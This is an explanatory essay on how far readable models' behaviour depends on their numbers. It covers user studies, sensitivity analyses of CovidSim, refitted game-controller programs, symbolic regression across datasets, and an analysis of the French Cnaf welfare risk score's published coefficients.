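Someone who follows a model correctly may still draw conclusions that it doesn't support. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The models used seven inputs, such as glucose, blood pressure and body mass index, to predict whether a person had a high risk of disease. Half the participants worked with a logistic regression and half with a decision tree.

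Each participant saw four explanations of different predictions:

- the model itself, as a tree or as an equation with a table of coefficients
- a bar chart of how important each input was overall
- a map of how the prediction for one person changed with two of the inputs
- a sentence giving the smallest change that would have reversed the prediction

Participants had to mark each of two statements below an explanation as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge one of them. The other was about something related that the explanation didn't determine, so the correct answer was "cannot infer".

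| Explanation | Right when the explanation settled the matter | Right when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Map for two inputs | 85% | about 24% |
| Bar chart of importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Smallest change | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

Xuan and colleagues show the three approximate figures only in a chart, so the values here come from their regression coefficients. On average, people chose "cannot infer" for about 28% of the statements where it was right and 19% of those where it was wrong, so they could barely tell the two kinds apart.

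The 50% for the model itself, no better than guessing between "true" and "false", is the figure that counts most against the view that a readable model shows everything. One statement about the tree said that raising a person's blood pressure to 130 would change the result from low to high risk. To check it, participants only had to follow the branches and compare 130 with a threshold. Slack's participants did much better with trees, but they had just worked through the same tree with nearly the same inputs, while Xuan's had to understand a new model and a new patient at once. Xuan's participants also rated the model itself as harder to understand than any of the other three explanations.

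The figures for the other statements are harder to interpret. The second statement about the same tree was that blood pressure had the most impact on this person's result. The researchers counted both "true" and "false" as mistakes, because a tree doesn't show how important its inputs are. But a participant who worked out that raising blood pressure would reverse the result, while raising body mass index to 38 would not, had some reason to answer "true". Part of the apparent error may be a disagreement about what "impact" means.

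Xuan and colleagues found a related mistake. People tended to treat the input at the top of the tree as the most important one. The loan tree, which tests income first, shows why this is unreliable. With thresholds of 1,800 for income and 30% for debt, the income test refuses one of the ten applicants and the debt test refuses five. Raising the thresholds to 2,600 and 45% swaps those counts. The order of the tests stays the same, so a reader who looks only at the structure cannot tell which test refuses more applicants.

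People working with the tree made more of these unsupported inferences than people working with the regression, although both groups understood the explanations' content about equally well. Xuan and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to misinterpret models that seem easy. When an explanation gave enough information to answer a question, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who didn't. When it did not, people who answered wrongly were more confident, and this difference was statistically significant for the model itself and for the bar chart.

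### Readers with more training

Laypeople are the right participants for testing whether a defendant or a loan applicant can read a model. But auditors, doctors and data scientists do most of the reading before a model goes into use, and there is less evidence about them. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues studied data scientists using two popular tools, one of which fits and plots additive models. The data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report. Training in statistics is therefore not enough to make someone read curves carefully.

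Rizzi and colleagues interviewed people who analyze business processes and showed them plots that explained a model's predictions. Participants with machine learning experience understood the plots more easily than the others did but found it harder to use them for decisions. They objected that the plots mainly showed correlations, not causes, so they were reluctant to recommend anything. The study was qualitative and its plots explained black boxes, but the objection also applies to readable models. Caruana and colleagues gave the same warning about their pneumonia curves.

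The researchers in the housing study read the model more successfully than their participants did. They saw from the coefficient of 350,000 that the model would overprice small apartments with many bathrooms, and they built their test cases around that flaw. They point out that this would have been much harder with a black box. They had the same formula as the participants, but they also had time, knew what a regression coefficient was, and were looking for a way to make the model fail. The participants were pricing one apartment after another for a flat fee of a dollar or two.

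This difference limits what the experiments show. They are good evidence against relying on people who use a model case by case to notice a bad number in it, but they provide little evidence about someone whose job is to inspect the model before anyone uses it. A coefficient read on its own can mislead even that person. For example, the eight-input housing model has a negative coefficient for the total number of rooms, which compensates for the overlap between that input and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. An inspector who mistook the negative sign for an error and changed it without refitting the other coefficients would make the model worse.

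### An experiment on the numbers alone

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues changed how they presented a model, Slack and colleagues changed the inputs, and Xuan and colleagues changed the type of explanation. None of these studies kept a model's structure fixed, changed a number and asked readers whether they noticed anything wrong. The second housing experiment came closest. It divided almost every coefficient by ten, but it also divided the prices by ten, so the new coefficients were as reasonable as the old ones.

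The housing data make it easy to design the missing experiment. Formula A is the original. For formula B, we can lower the value of a bathroom to 150,000 dollars and refit the other two numbers so that the predictions for the ten ordinary test apartments stay as close as possible to A's:

```
A:  price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000
B:  price = 150,000 × bathrooms + 1,160 × square feet − 160,000
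```

| Apartment | Formula A | Formula B |
|---|---|---|
| One bathroom, 540 sq ft | 630,000 | 616,400 |
| One bathroom, 1,240 sq ft | 1,330,000 | 1,428,400 |
| Two bathrooms, 1,530 sq ft | 1,970,000 | 1,914,800 |
| Three bathrooms, 726 sq ft | 1,516,000 | 1,132,160 |
| Three bathrooms, 350 sq ft | 1,140,000 | 696,000 |

For the ten ordinary apartments, the two formulas differ by about 64,000 dollars on average. That is half the average error people made when guessing the output of a formula they could see, so few would notice the difference from ordinary cases. For the two odd apartments, the formulas differ by about 384,000 and 444,000 dollars. A reader who can judge the coefficients should be able to predict these larger differences without seeing any apartment.

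The experiment would need five groups. One group would see the formula with blanks in place of the numbers, so that A and B look the same. Two more groups would see the numbers, one group for A and the other for B. The last two would also see A and B respectively with their numbers, along with a short list of the prices the formula gives to an apartment of fixed size with one, two and three bathrooms. Everyone would first say which part of the formula, if any, looks wrong, and then name a kind of apartment that the formula would misprice.

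People who object to the bathroom coefficient in A have found the problem. But some people object to everything, so the researchers would have to subtract the share who make the same objection to B. The group with blanks shows how many people object to the structure alone, for example because it ignores bedrooms. The groups with the list of prices show whether readers need to see what a number does to judge it.

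Suppose half of one group finds the problem and 65% of another does. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big(0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.65 \times 0.35\big)}{(0.65 - 0.5)^2} \approx 166$$

people. Five groups would need about 850, which is fewer than the first housing experiment had. The same test could go to real-estate agents, who know what a bathroom is worth, and to statisticians, who know how coefficients depend on each other. Another group could use a language model, since Bordt and colleagues found such models good at debugging additive models.

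If agents object to A much more often than to B, Rudin's claim that people can see and dispute a wrong number holds for readers who know the subject. If this difference appears only when agents also see the list of prices, designers should print examples of a model's behavior next to its numbers. A version with the loan tree would also need to give readers the applicants' data, because they can use general knowledge to judge what a bathroom is worth but not what an income threshold of 1,800 does.

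## How far behavior moves when only the numbers change

A computer can keep a model's structure fixed, change its numbers and record how the output changes. Nobody has yet run this kind of experiment on readers. In some real models the output changes only a little, as people who think exact numbers seldom matter would expect, but in others it changes a lot, which fits the view that the numbers hold most of the behavior. The result depends heavily on which numbers one changes, by how much, and whether one changes them together.

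### Changing one number at a time

A "one-factor-at-a-time" analysis changes one number, records the output, and restores the number before changing the next. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* describes this approach as the most popular in the literature. The results are easy to interpret because every change in the output has a single cause. If the output is a weighted sum of the numbers, they are also complete, because the separate effects add up to the combined effect.

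In the loan tree, the effect of moving both thresholds isn't the sum of the effects of moving each one, because each effect depends on the other threshold. Applicant 5 earns 2,500 and has a debt share of 40%. With an income threshold of 2,600 and a debt threshold of 30%, the applicant fails both tests, and failing either is enough for a refusal. Moving one threshold at a time would therefore show no effect on this applicant, even though moving both, to 1,800 and 45%, results in a loan.

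Changing one number at a time misses a larger share of the possible settings when a model has more numbers. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* gives a geometric proof, which runs roughly like this. If every number is rescaled to run from −1 to 1, with its current value at 0, the possible settings form a cube. Every setting the method tries lies on one of the axes, inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. With two numbers, the ball is a circle that fills 79% of a square, but with ten it fills only 0.25% of the cube.

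Researchers still analyze sensitivity by varying one factor at a time. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) reviewed published analyses field by field. Of 78 papers in environmental science, 44 used a nonlinear model and only 6 a linear one, yet 22 varied one factor at a time. In economics and finance, eight papers varied one factor at a time and five varied the factors together.

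### Dividing up the variance

The alternative is to move all the numbers at once. One draws each number at random from a plausible range, runs the model, and repeats this many times. The outputs will vary, and the Sobol index of a number is the share of that variance which the number accounts for by itself:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Here Y is the output and X_i is one of the numbers. E[Y | X_i] is the average output when X_i has a particular value and everything else varies. If this average hardly changes as X_i changes, the index is close to 0. *Identifiability of the spatial SEIR-HCD model of COVID-19 propagation* (2024) describes the index as the fraction by which the variance of Y would be expected to fall if X_i could be fixed.

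In the example formula Y = A·B, A and B vary independently. Both have a mean of 1, and their variances are 0.04 and 0.16, respectively.

- For a given A, the average output is A × 1 = A, which has a variance of 0.04.
- For a given B, the average output is B, which has a variance of 0.16.
- The variance of Y is E[A²]·E[B²] − 1 = 1.04 × 1.16 − 1 = 0.2064.
- The indices are therefore 0.04 / 0.2064 = 0.19 for A and 0.16 / 0.2064 = 0.78 for B.

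The remaining 0.03 is the share of the variance due to interaction, which appears only when A and B both vary. The total-effect index, which combines a number's own effect with every interaction it takes part in, is 0.22 for A and 0.81 for B.

Interaction is small here because multiplication behaves much like addition when both numbers stay near 1. If both means were 0, the average output for any given A would be A × 0 = 0, and the same would hold for B. Both indices would then be 0, and all of the variance would come from interaction. Moving one number at a time away from the center wouldn't change the output, because the other factor would still be 0. The formula is the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell from its structure alone how strongly the numbers interact.

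The index also depends on the ranges. If A's standard deviation doubles, its variance rises to 0.16 and its index from 0.19 to 0.46, even though the formula is unchanged. Ranges are often guesses. In *The impact of human behavioral adaptation stratified by immune status on COVID-19*, a one-at-a-time analysis of an epidemic model for South Korea, the researchers assumed a range of ±25% wherever they had no reliable data.

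How much a parameter matters also depends on which output is measured. *DEpiABS* (2026) presents an epidemic simulator in which people decide how to behave as the disease spreads. For the number of infections, the probabilities of meeting and infecting someone had total-effect indices at least 45% higher than those of any other group of parameters. For the number of people making each decision, these probabilities were only narrowly ahead of the parameters that govern decisions.

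Calculating the indices takes many runs. The *DEpiABS* analysis used 1,024 × (2d + 2) runs for d parameters, which would be 40,960 runs for a model with 19. That many runs would take little computing time for a loan tree but a lot for a simulation of a whole country.

### An epidemic simulation with 940 parameters

CovidSim, from Imperial College London, simulates individual people who infect each other at home, school, university and work. The British government relied partly on CovidSim when it turned to suppressing COVID-19 in March 2020. Nobody could work through the program by hand, so it fails Lipton's test of simulatability. But its code is public and its parameters have names and descriptions, so it is a good test of how much a reader would learn from a list of their values.

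Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, counted 940 parameters in CovidSim. Many, such as those for vaccination, were not used to simulate COVID-19 at the time. With advice from the Imperial team, the researchers varied 60 parameters in preliminary rounds and kept the 19 that most affected the output. They gave each a range based on data or expert opinion, with every value in the range equally likely. Their software concentrated its runs on the parameters that turned out to matter, so 3,000 runs per scenario were enough.

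They studied two scenarios from Report 9, the Imperial paper that had influenced the government. In both, infected people isolate, their households quarantine, and the simulated government turns school closures and social distancing on and off based on the number of new intensive-care cases per week.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People whom each case infects at the start (R₀) | 2.4 | 2.6 |
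| Weekly intensive-care cases that turn measures on / off | 60 / 15 | 400 / 300 |
| Variance in deaths due to the 19 parameters individually | just under 80% | about 90% |
| Variance due to the top three | about 50% | about 67% |
| Relative spread of deaths ÷ relative spread of parameters | 3.1 | 2.0 |

The top three parameters were the same in both scenarios. One was the latent period, the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, which ranged from 3 to 6 days and mattered mainly early on. The others were the level of contact remaining under social distancing and the delay before infected people isolate, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.5 days.

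Three numbers out of 940 accounted for at least half of the variance. This is consistent with the view that most exact values don't matter, and it resembles the few stiff directions in sloppy models. But the numbers that did matter had large effects. In scenario 1, Report 9 predicted 8,700 deaths, and the current version of the program gives 9,500 with the same settings. The average across the 3,000 runs was almost double that, and the least favorable settings gave five to six times the number in Report 9. In scenario 2, a single run with the default values took about 600 days to reach 50,000 deaths, whereas other plausible values led to that total in under 200 days.

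Part of the gap between the default prediction and the average probably comes from ranges that are not centered on the defaults. The delay before isolation, for instance, is one day by default but averages two days across its range. A reader who saw the default in the input file could not tell that it was near the optimistic end.

The indices leave out some of the most influential numbers: R₀ and the two intensive-care triggers. Edeling and colleagues treat these three as part of the scenario and keep them fixed while the 19 parameters vary. They acknowledge that the three could be grouped with the other parameters, and the program takes them as inputs like any other number. Only these three change between scenario 1 and scenario 2, but the default prediction rises from 9,500 deaths to more than 50,000. That is about as large a change as the worst combination of all 19 parameters produced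 in scenario 1.

Even so, neither scenario matched the recorded deaths well, because the simulated epidemic started too slowly. The researchers also estimated the triggers from British hospital data, which gave 238 and 46, but the fit was little better. They expect that adjusting R₀ and the starting conditions would help more. They also note that the program's structure did not explicitly represent the spread of the virus in hospitals and care homes, and that it lacked face masks and contact tracing. Raising R₀ might make the simulated deaths match the national total, but it would not make the program represent deaths in care homes.

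### Refitting a game controller

Sensitivity analysis shows how far the output moves when the numbers vary at random. Refitting searches for the best numbers, so it shows how much a fixed structure can do. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) had a language model write Python programs that play video games. After each game, the language model revised the program using the score and a record of the play.

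One of the games was Flappy Bird, in which the player makes a falling bird flap to pass through gaps between pipes. The finished program is a list of rules with thresholds. For example, it flaps if the bird is more than 500 pixels below the top of the screen, or if the next pipes are far away and the bird is more than 50 pixels below the middle of the gap.

The researchers then changed the game's physics in eight ways and tested three finished controllers, unmodified, under each change. All three survived the full 20,000 steps under stronger gravity, added drag, a sudden increase in gravity during the game, and a narrower gap. Under the other four changes, a controller failed in five cases. For each failure, the researchers refitted only the controller's constants, which restored full survival in three cases and improved the other two.

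This evidence is unusually direct because the structure stayed fixed. Where the controllers kept working without repair, the original constants were good enough for physics the controllers had not encountered before. In the three repaired cases, the constants alone had caused the failure, so a reader who inspected the structure would have found nothing wrong.

When gravity was reversed, however, refitting did not restore successful play, and Ahmed and colleagues say that this would take a structural change. In the controller they print, every line that makes the bird flap follows a test for whether the bird is too low. If gravity pulled the bird toward the ceiling, flapping could help only if it pushed the bird down, so the program would have to flap when the bird was too high. Changing a threshold cannot reverse the direction of the test.

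The same program contains four constants that have no effect at any value. One is used to check whether the bird is falling faster than 0.5 pixels per step, but the program does nothing in either case. The other three, 1.5, 3.0 and 20, have no effect for the same reason. The bird's direction of movement matters only when it is between 80 and 100 pixels from the top, though a hurried reader would conclude that the program responds to the bird's speed in many situations. A careful reader can tell from the program's structure, without any data, how much these numbers matter.

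### Was it the structure or the constants?

Ahmed and colleagues also describe a revision that greatly improved a program for Pong, a table-tennis game in which scores run from −21 to 21. The earlier version moved the paddle toward the ball's current height and stopped within 8 pixels of it. It scored −8. The language model then had the program aim for where the ball would be five steps later, and cut the tolerance to 4 pixels:

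```
target = ball height + lead × ball's vertical speed
if paddle is above target by more than tol:   move down
if paddle is below target by more than tol:   move up
otherwise:                                    stay

earlier version:  lead = 0   tol = 8
later version:    lead = 5   tol = 4
```

The new version scored +18. As the listing shows, the two versions can be written as a single program with different constants. But most people would call this a change of structure, because the program now uses the ball's speed, which it had ignored before. Gambhir and colleagues had the same problem with zero, because changing a coefficient from zero to any other value adds an input.

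Even if we count the lead as structure, the comparison doesn't show how much it contributed, because the tolerance changed at the same time.

| | Tolerance of 8 pixels | Tolerance of 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| No lead | −8 | ? |
| Lead of 5 steps | ? | +18 |

The missing scores would separate the two effects and show whether they interact. A tighter tolerance might even hurt performance without the lead, for example by making the paddle jitter around an outdated target. Anyone with the program could fill in the table in a few minutes.

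A larger comparison raises the same difficulty. In *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write short programs that control simulated machines. In one version of the search, the language model also chose the numbers. In the other, software replaced every number in each program with a placeholder, and an optimizer adjusted the values for 100 rounds before the program was scored. Both versions had the same amount of time, two to ten hours depending on the task.

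| Task | Reward when the language model chose the numbers | Reward with an optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Swing a pendulum upright | 533 | 591 |
| Catch a ball in a cup | 575 | 755 |
| Two-legged "cheetah" | 159.1 | 252 |
| Four-legged robot | 62.1 | 181.3 |
| Unitree A1, a commercial four-legged robot | 33.8 | 152.5 |

For the walking tasks, a reward of 100 corresponds to about one meter per second. The best program for the Unitree A1 therefore walked at about 1.5 meters per second with the optimizer and 0.3 without it. (The task was to walk backward.)

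The table compares the final programs from two separate searches, so the four-and-a-half-fold difference in speed doesn't measure the effect of changing only the numbers in one program. An optimizer also changes which structures survive. If the language model writes a good structure with bad numbers, the program gets a low score and the search is likely to discard it. With an optimizer, the same structure is scored with better numbers, and the language model can build on it. Isolating the effect of the numbers would require running the final program with the language model's original values. Gallego's river experiment made that kind of comparison. Adjusting five constants in a fixed program raised welfare by 17%, a real but much smaller improvement.

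### Tests that always pass

The programs that Bosio and colleagues print are under 35 lines long, and they illustrate a different way for numbers to change behavior. The program for catching a ball includes these lines, slightly simplified:

```
if |ball x − cup x| > −12.071:
    move the cup sideways, by −5.66 × (cup x − ball x)
if |ball z − cup z| > −7.763:
    move the cup up or down, by 1.023 × (cup z − ball z)
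```

An absolute value is never negative, so both tests always pass, although the program still looks as if it makes two decisions. The language model presumably wrote the tests to keep the cup still within a small tolerance. The cup did better without one, and the optimizer could change only numbers, so it removed the tolerance by moving the thresholds below zero.

The four-legged robot's program has a larger unused part. It first tests whether a variable called `torso_upright` is below 1.131, and has two more branches in case the test fails. If the variable measures uprightness on a scale that ends at 1, as is common in such simulations, the test always passes and the robot never uses those two branches, which contain 12 joint settings each. Bosio and colleagues note that one could simplify their programs further by working out what the variables represent and what limits they have. Without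 those limits, a reader can't tell which parts of the program can ever run.

Numbers can also do the opposite and create a distinction where the structure has none. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a program that controls a simulated racing car. If the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, the program sets a target engine speed of 0.44, and otherwise it sets 0.40. Both branches use the same formula with the same three coefficients, so the test has an effect only because the two targets differ. With the numbers blanked out, the branches are identical and the test looks pointless.

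Earlier researchers had found that racing programs could finish tracks they had not trained on, while neural networks crashed, and they credited the programs' form. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs coped better because they drove more slowly. They trained new neural networks after lowering one number in the training objective, the weight on forward speed, from 1.0 to 0.5. The average lap time on one training track rose from 54 to 77 seconds. On two unfamiliar tracks where every earlier network had crashed, 76% and 69% of the new networks that had mastered the training track finished. On two others, all such networks finished, though there were only four. Part of the advantage credited to the programs' form therefore came from their slower driving.

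In another of Ahmed and colleagues' experiments, the behavior depends almost entirely on the numbers. To make a simulated cheetah run, the language model wrote 14 terms, such as the body's angle, its forward speed and two rhythms that depend only on the clock. A search then fitted a weight for each term at each of six joints, 84 weights in all. The program applies no force when every weight is zero, but with the fitted weights the cheetah ran 212 meters in 1,000 steps. The list of terms alone doesn't show whether the cheetah moves to a fixed rhythm or reacts to the position of its body. The rhythmic terms received smaller weights, which shows that it mostly reacts.

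### One formula for many systems

Scientists often want a formula whose constants change from case to case. Every planet has its own mass, but the law of gravity is the same for all of them. *Multi-view symbolic regression* searches for such formulas by looking at several datasets at once. Russeil, Olivetti de França and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multi-view Symbolic Regression methods in physical sciences*, write the problem as

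$$\min_{f}\; \underset{i=1..k}{\mathrm{agg}}\; \Big( \min_{\theta^i}\, \mathcal{L}\big(f(x^i;\theta^i),\, y^i\big) \Big)$$

For each candidate formula f, the inner step finds the constants θⁱ that best fit dataset i, and 𝓛 measures the remaining error. The outer step combines these errors, for instance by taking their maximum or sum, and searches for the formula with the lowest combined error. Some programs also allow constants that have the same value in every dataset.

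Russeil and colleagues tested four programs on real measurements: the brightness of six exploding stars, 26 galaxy rotation curves (each combining data from many galaxies), five experiments on an enzyme, friction in six pipes, and the number of links per node in eight networks. One of the programs found this formula for the brightness of an exploding star at time t:

$$\text{brightness} = \big|K^{t} + B\big|^{A t}$$

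K is the same for all the stars, while A and B are fitted to each one. The next table uses invented values, with K = 0.5, to show the effects of A and B.

| t | A = 1, B = 0.2 | A = 0.5, B = 0.2 | A = 1, B = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| −1 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

Halving A makes the star brighten and fade more slowly. Doubling B slows the fading but barely affects the rise. At time 0 the brightness is 1 in every column, because any nonzero number raised to the power 0 is 1. The formula fixes that point, and the constants determine how quickly the brightness rises and falls on either side of it.

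For the rotation curves, the most accurate formula on the test points needed only two constants per curve and one constant shared by all the curves. This is good evidence that a single structure can cover many different systems. But each extra constant weakens such evidence, since a formula with enough of them would fit anything. Russeil and colleagues therefore limited every program to two or four constants per dataset except Operon, which has no such limit. Given more time, Operon found the largest number of accurate formulas, but many had too many constants.

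Shared constants need a limit too. One program, PySR, fitted the exploding-star data well with two constants per star but added seven shared ones. Russeil and colleagues expect that experts would reject the formula as too hard to interpret. They recommend either capping both kinds of constant or penalizing them, for example by description length.

A constant that changes from system to system may also stand for a missing input. The pipe data come from experiments published in 1933 with pipes of increasing roughness. PySR found an accurate formula with one constant fitted to each pipe and three shared by all of them. Roughness can take any value, and Russeil and colleagues say that it should ideally be part of the equation. Without it, the formula can't predict friction in a seventh pipe until someone measures that pipe and refits the constant.

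Their test was fairly easy in this respect. They held back a fifth of the points from every dataset, so a formula only had to predict more points for a star or pipe it had already been fitted to. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test. Its benchmark has 118 problems from current research, and 52 of them ask for one formula that covers several groups, some of which the language model never sees during its search. In one problem, the model is given data on how 11 crystals bend light, and its formula is tested on three other materials. For each new material, the evaluators keep the formula's structure fixed, fit the material's own constants to some of its measurements, and check the formula against the rest.

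Huang and colleagues also give a formula zero for scientific validity, however well it fits, if it hides the data in a lookup table or uses too many fitted constants. Across fourteen language models, this happened on 0% to 9.3% of problems. Counting constants would not catch Boué's formula, which needs only one, so a complete check would also have to count digits.

Most submissions passed this check, but a good fit was still a poor guide to whether a formula made scientific sense. For one nuclear physics problem, a language model's best-fitting formula contained a peak that does not exist in nature. When Huang and colleagues compared pairs of submissions for the same problem, the better-fitting one was also more valid in only 53.6% of cases, counting ties as half.

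### Changes that refitting cannot produce

Refitting can switch off parts of a model, as the ball-catching program shows, but it can't add new ones. For example, it can't make the loan tree use an applicant's savings or add a hospital to CovidSim. Some of the exploding stars brightened a second time about 30 days after their peak. Russeil and colleagues found no formula within their limits on length and parameters that could reproduce this, whatever its constants.

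The language a program is written in can also limit its behavior. In *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search*, Gumin, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated short programs for 14 games in a small language of their own. Two of the games show limits that can't be removed by adjusting a constant. In one, both the programs and a neural network learned to circle a button and press it repeatedly, but the best program scored 24 and the network 157 because the language doesn't let programs press the button as often. In the other, a maze game, the best program had no memory and chose its direction from the distances to nearby walls and the direction of the goal. Gumin and colleagues saw it escape from narrow dead ends, but they warn that it may get stuck in wide ones, where it would have to move away from the goal for a while.

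These limits depend on where the program leaves blanks for fitted numbers. The Flappy Bird program could not cope with reversed gravity because it compares the bird's height directly with a threshold. If it multiplied both sides of that comparison by a fitted constant, the optimizer could set the constant to −1 and turn "lower than" into "higher than". Designers can deliberately leave room for such changes. For the cheetah, Ahmed and colleagues told the language model to include terms liberally, even doubtful ones, since the search could reduce useless weights to zero. Extra blanks make the structure more adaptable, but each one removes something a reader could have known without seeing the numbers.

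## Welfare risk scores: what audits found in France and Amsterdam

Welfare agencies use readable models to decide which households' finances to inspect, and a badly chosen number can put someone who did nothing wrong through a stressful investigation. Rudin expects people to find such numbers by reading the model. An auditor could also run the model on claimants, without reading the formula, and look at who gets the highest scores. France and Amsterdam allow a comparison of the two approaches because outsiders have obtained both the models and figures on the people they scored.

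### A published score

The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales, or Cnaf, heads the local offices that pay family, housing, minimum-income and in-work benefits to 13.8 million French households. The amounts depend largely on what claimants declare, so mistakes lead to overpayments and underpayments. In January 2026 Cnaf began using a new version of the risk score that helps its inspectors choose files, and published the code and coefficients. *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (Cnaf, 2026) explains how the agency's statisticians built the score.

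The model's designers chose logistic regression because people can read it. They fitted it to 12,000 files drawn at random for inspection, so the data don't reflect earlier inspectors' ideas about whom to suspect. They left out sex, address, nationality, past inspections and most data on behavior, such as how often a claimant logs in.

The score combines two models because France changed how people declare their income. Since March 2025 (October 2024 in five areas), the quarterly forms for two benefits have come pre-filled with figures from employers and other agencies. Model 1 has 17 variables and covers the months before the change, while model 2 has 11 and covers the months after it. Each score is based on the previous two years, and each model is weighted by the number of those months it covers. Model 1 drops out of the score in March 2027.

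In a logistic regression, each characteristic multiplies the odds of the outcome by a fixed factor, its odds ratio. We can therefore use the published odds ratios to compare two invented households by hand. The first is a couple who both work, together earn more than twice the minimum wage, and receive only a child allowance for two young children. The second is a single mother who earns a little less than the minimum wage and lives with a 20-year-old student. She receives 600 euros a month in benefits, including 260 euros of in-work benefit.

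| Characteristic | Couple, model 1 | Couple, model 2 | Single mother, model 1 | Single mother, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults' work situation | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Income | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Total benefits | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| In-work benefit | 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Child support on quarterly forms | 1 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Child over 19 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Child who is a student | 1 | – | 1.5 | – |
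| **Product** | **0.40** | **0.32** | **19.0** | **9.8** |

The products leave out each model's constant, so they aren't probabilities, but the constant multiplies every household's odds equally and doesn't affect the order within a model. The single mother's odds are 48 times the couple's in model 1 and 31 times in model 2. If the couple had a 2% chance of the kind of overpayment model 1 predicts, she would have a 49% chance. As the weight shifts from one model to the other, a household's rank can change even if its circumstances stay the same.

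In the table of odds ratios, the factor for child support is 1.9 both for people who declare that they receive it and for people who declare that they don't. Only households to which the question doesn't apply get a factor of 1. The input therefore seems to identify people who file quarterly declarations, who make up more than half of claimants. The agency's summary diagram lists child support among the things that raise the risk, and someone who knew only the names of the inputs would have concluded that the model penalizes separated parents for receiving support.

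In *Mémoire en observations*, a brief to France's highest administrative court, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and its allies point out that two inputs, for a child who is a student and a child without work, count only children over 16. That threshold is in the code but not in the agency's explanatory note. They also complain that the note doesn't specify whether "income" means one person's or the whole household's.

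Publication also lets anyone check some accusations. Neither new model has an input for disability benefits, though La Quadrature du Net (2026) lists them among the factors that raise a score. That may have been true of earlier versions.

### Six hundred euros over six months

The score estimates the chance that a file contains an overpayment that totals at least 600 euros and lasts at least six months. About 18% of the random files contained one. Inspectors also find underpayments, which make up a quarter of the money they correct, but these don't count toward the target. The agency's reason is that 90% of underpayments are corrected within two years without an inspection, compared with 40% of overpayments. It added the six-month minimum to avoid inspecting files where the problem would have resolved itself.

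Both thresholds date from the 2018 version of the score. Benefits have since risen with inflation, so the same mistake now produces a larger overpayment in euros. For example, an error that adds 10% to a monthly benefit of 950 euros for six months produces an overpayment of 570 euros, which is outside the target. If the benefit rises by 10%, the same error produces an overpayment of 627 euros, which is inside the target. Cnaf acknowledges that the target will cover more people than before, although nobody decided to give smaller errors more weight.

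The target's thresholds also help explain the factor for total benefits. An overpayment of 600 euros over six months averages 100 euros a month, so a household that receives very little can hardly have one. The agency explains the higher odds for households that receive more than 200 euros a month this way. Part of the factor of 1.5 or 1.8 therefore reflects the size of error the agency chose to look for, rather than how often these households make mistakes.

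Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025), the minutes of a working group on the model's biases, mentions 1,000 euros as an example of a different threshold for the target. The agency had looked at descriptive statistics for other thresholds and found none more suitable. It considered it too much work to determine fully how a different threshold would change the results, since it would have to select the variables again and build a new model. A full test would take that work, but refitting the same 17 variables to a 1,000-euro target would take a computer seconds and show whether the same households still get the highest scores. Until someone does this, the effect of the threshold, the most basic number in the system, will remain unknown.

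### The child over 19 and the corrected form

The statisticians tried age thresholds of 18, 19 and 20 for the input about older children. All three were statistically significant, but 19 correlated best with the target, so the statisticians kept it. They also cite the benefit rules, under which a child counts as dependent only while earning less than 55% of the minimum wage, and older children are more likely to work. Some family benefits also stop soon after 19, so a family that doesn't report a change may be overpaid.

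These reasons justify having an age threshold, but they would have justified 18 or 20 almost as well. The choice matters for families whose child's age falls between the possible thresholds. In model 2, the input multiplies the odds by 2.1, so the single mother's product would be 4.7 instead of 9.8 if her child were just below the threshold. Of the 6% of households to which the input applies, 32% had an overpayment in the target range, compared with 17% of other households.

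The largest factor for a claimant's own action is 2.9, in model 2. It applies to people who have lowered the prefilled income on at least two quarterly forms, by more than 150 euros a month on average, if the unit that examines such corrections has not looked at theirs. Cnaf's *Séance du comité d’éthique sur les usages des données* (2025), the minutes of a meeting a month before the working group's, records the agency's explanation that such corrections are rare and usually wrong. Some are right, most often because an employer's figures arrived late. People whose corrections are right can still get the factor if the unit has not had time to examine their file.

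The agency describes the factor as multiplying the risk by 2.9, but 2.9 is an odds ratio, so the probability rises by less. The factor would raise a household's risk from the average of 18% to 39%, about 2.2 times as high.

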